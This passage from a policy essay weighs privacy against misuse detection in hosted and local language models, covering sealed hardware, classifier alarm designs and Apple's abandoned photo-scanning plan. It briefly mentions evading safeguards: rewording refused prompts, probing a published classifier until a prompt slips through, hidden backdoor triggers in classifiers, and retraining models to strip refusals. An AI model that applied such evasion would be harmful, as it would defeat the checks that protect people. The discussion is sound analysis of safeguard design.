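Sealing the hardware barely slows a model if engineers set it up properly. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same models on the same machine with the protection on and off. With it on, well-configured models produced text about 1% to 3% more slowly, while standard software lost 30% to 40% of its speed. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in a low figure, and they didn't test whether the protection holds. But they explain the gap convincingly. Each instruction the processor sends to the graphics chip takes about 12 millionths of a second longer when the channel is encrypted. In one test, producing a token took 181 instructions, and when they were sent one at a time, the machine took 2.4 times as long with the protection on. Sending them as a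 single bundle reduced the slowdown to 4%.

Homomorphic encryption removes the need to trust the hardware by computing on encrypted data. The toy numbers from the section on identity checks can illustrate this. Cubing 2 and 4 and keeping the remainder after division by 33 encrypts them as 8 and 31. A server that has neither original number can multiply 8 by 31 and keep the remainder, 17, which is also the encryption of 2 × 4 = 8. A language model needs billions of additions as well as multiplications, and schemes that allow both replace each number with a very large encrypted object, so every step requires much more computation. *OpenPcc* cites a 2025 system called THOR that uses this method to produce about 0.2 tokens a second. At that speed, a 300-token answer would take 25 minutes, while ordinary hosted models take seconds. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) therefore concludes that sealed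 hardware is the only practical option for now.

### A safety classifier inside the machine

A provider could put a safety classifier in the sealed machine next to the model. The classifier would read every prompt, as the model already does. The loss of privacy would depend on what the classifier was allowed to send out.

If the classifier sent out nothing and blocked nothing, users would have the full privacy of the sealed machine, but the classifier would be pointless. A provider might let it add to a weekly total, such as the number of prompts about making weapons. The total could show that a problem was growing, but not who was responsible.

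The classifier could instead refuse a request without telling the provider. The user would lose almost no privacy, provided the machine pads its answers so that their length doesn't reveal a refusal. This would stop some people from getting dangerous help. It would also annoy others, such as a security researcher asking about an old flaw, but a mistaken refusal is far less serious than a police visit.

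A user whose request is refused can keep rewording it, though, and a machine that keeps no record of the attempts can't count them. The analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia told CBINEWS that no system can detect behavior over time without retaining some information. The sealed machine could keep encrypted notes that only approved software can open, but these would contain information about its users, which Apple's design forbids it to store.

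The next possibility is a one-bit alarm, which tells the provider that an account has broken the rules but not how. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing sends slightly more information, reporting a category and severity. The provider can close the account or ask the user for an explanation, but it can't check whether the alarm is correct. In the earlier illustration, only about one alarm in a thousand was correct.

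Waiting for several alarms before acting makes a provider less likely to flag an innocent person. If that person has 100 chats a month and each has a 0.1% chance of setting off a false alarm, the chance of at least one alarm in a month is about 10%, but the chance of three or more is only about 0.015%. This assumes that the errors are independent, which they aren't for someone like a crime novelist, who writes about crime in many chats. A provider that waited for a third alarm might also have missed the woman in Florida, whose arrest seems to have followed threatening messages on just two mornings.

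A one-bit alarm can also reveal much more than one bit over time if the provider can change the classifier at will. The provider might check for mentions of divorce on Monday and of a sheriff's deputy on Tuesday. Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish more than a million possibilities (2²⁰ = 1,048,576). To prevent this, the provider would have to fix the question publicly and limit how often the machine can answer it.

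To ban a user, a provider also has to link an alarm to an account. Apple designed its system to keep its servers from learning who sent a request, so it can't tell whom to ban. A provider that wants to ban users has to give up some of that anonymity, perhaps by using the lasting pseudonyms discussed earlier.

Finally, the machine could release the flagged chat itself. Reviewers could then dismiss false alarms, warn victims and give the police something to act on. In the illustration, they would read roughly a million innocent chats out of a billion. The other 999 million would stay sealed, which is an improvement on a service where an employee or a court could reach any of them. But false alarms would still expose the same people they expose today.

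The two cases from the section on police reports show how much depends on this choice.

| What leaves the machine | What the provider learns | Van Rootselaar's account, June 2025 | The Florida woman, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | No ban | No arrest |
| A refusal, to the user only | Nothing | ChatGPT might have stopped answering, but no ban | No arrest |
| A one-bit alarm | That the account was flagged | A ban, with no evidence to give the police | A ban, but probably no arrest |
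| The flagged chat | Everything in that chat | A ban and a decision about calling the police, as happened | A report to the police, as happened |

For most kinds of misuse, refusals plus a rare alarm seem a reasonable compromise. Threats against particular people are harder to handle because an alarm without the chat doesn't identify whom to protect. A provider could let the machine release a chat only when the classifier is very confident that someone has threatened a named target. That rule would not have released Van Rootselaar's chats if, as OpenAI claims, her account showed no credible and imminent plan.

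A user could appeal an alarm by showing the provider her own copy of the chat. The machine could sign each conversation before returning it to her phone, so that she could prove she hadn't edited it.

Some companies don't attempt any of this. Phala's *Private Inference* advertises sealed processing without logs and lists a model labeled "uncensored". This combination gives up nearly all the misuse prevention a hosted service could offer.

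### Apple's plan to scan photos

Civil libertarians object that once a company has built a scanner, a government can order the company to scan for other things. Apple's experience is the best available test of this argument.

In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones in the United States would check photos for known child sexual abuse images before uploading them to iCloud, its online storage. The phone would compare a fingerprint of each photo with a list from child-protection groups. Apple's staff would be able to see low-resolution copies of the matching photos only after about 30 matches. If the photos showed abuse, Apple would close the account and report it. The company estimated the risk of wrongly flagging an account at less than one in a trillion per year.

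More than 90 civil-society groups asked Apple to drop the plan. Jonathan Mayer and Anunay Kulshrestha, two Princeton researchers who had built a similar system, warned in The Washington Post that the technology was dangerous. Their design was not limited to abuse images, so a government could use it against political speech by supplying a different list. Apple replied that it would refuse such demands. It paused the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. By 2023 an Apple executive was making the critics' argument that scanning for one kind of content opens the door to bulk surveillance.

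The scanner never ran, so nobody can know whether a government would have taken it over. But scanning has expanded beyond its first purpose before. Microsoft helped develop PhotoDNA in 2009 to find child abuse images on companies' servers. In 2016 Microsoft, Facebook, Twitter and YouTube agreed to share fingerprints of terrorist propaganda in much the same way, an addition many people would welcome.

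Governments also give secret orders. In February 2025 The Washington Post reported that Britain had told Apple to build a way into encrypted iCloud data. Instead of doing so, Apple stopped offering its strongest encryption to British users. A company that can withdraw a feature from one country could presumably also be told to add a target there.

Dropping the plan also had a downside. In 2024, a woman whose relative had abused her as an infant and shared pictures of the abuse sued Apple for failing to look for such images.

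### Can the design prevent a change of target?

Defenders of sealed classifiers can offer three replies, and Apple's 2021 plan contained an early version of each. Apple planned to publish a fingerprint of the list so people could confirm that every iPhone had the same list. The list would include an image only if child-protection groups in at least two countries had supplied it. A threshold of 30 matches would have limited what the scanner could reveal.

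Public code is a good defense against secret orders. With a log like the one for Private Cloud Compute, a provider can't secretly install a new classifier, because phones wouldn't connect to a server running it until the software's measurement was public. A court that wanted deleted chats, as Judge Wang did in 2025, would have to make the provider release new software that saved them. An order could still do harm for up to 90 days before researchers saw the software, and publication doesn't stop a government that passes its law openly.

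A classifier is also harder to inspect than ordinary code, because its behavior depends on millions of learned numbers. No expert can read them and list everything it will flag. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed that whoever trains a classifier can hide a trigger in it that testing won't find, and that for some kinds of model even full access to the numbers won't reveal it. Publishing the classifier also creates a safety risk, since an attacker can download it and test prompts until one gets through.

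Fixed target lists work much better for images than for conversations. A provider can check whether an image is on a list of abuse images, but there is no list of the sentences people write before a shooting. The provider has to define a category such as "planning violence" instead, and a government could stretch that category to cover a protest without renaming it.

Limiting the output is the most reliable of the three, because it holds even if someone changes what the classifier looks for. If the classifier can only refuse, a government that takes it over can censor questions about Tiananmen Square but can't find out who asked them. An alarm tied to an account would give the government a list of names, and including the text would give it the evidence as well. This is a strong argument for letting the machine release as little as possible, and for building it so that releasing more would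 require new software that everyone can see.

### Scanners inside local models

Some people who worry about misuse of downloadable models might want to run the classifier on the user's computer, where it could check each prompt to a local model and refuse or report the dangerous ones.

Apple released part of what it announced in 2021 in roughly this form. iPhones can warn a child who receives or is about to send a nude picture in Messages. Apple first planned to notify the parents of children under 13, but dropped this before releasing the feature. The check happens on the phone, and Apple learns nothing. Few people now object to it, which suggests that people mind a scanner on their own devices much less when it can't report anyone.

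A local scanner that reports people would be worse than one in a sealed data center, because a hosted classifier can check only what users choose to send, while a laptop also holds photos, letters, medical records and other people's messages. A government that had obtained one kind of report from the laptop would probably ask for the scanner to cover those files too. A journalist who stays offline to protect her source would have a program on her own machine that could report her when she reconnected.

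The scanner also wouldn't work very well, because someone who controls the computer can delete it or run a copy of the model without it, much as people already retrain models to remove their refusals. To prevent this, computer makers would have to sell machines that run only approved models, and users would no longer control their hardware. Without such a lock, a skilled extortionist would remove the scanner in a few minutes, while the woman asking her laptop how to leave her husband probably wouldn't know how to remove it or that it was there.
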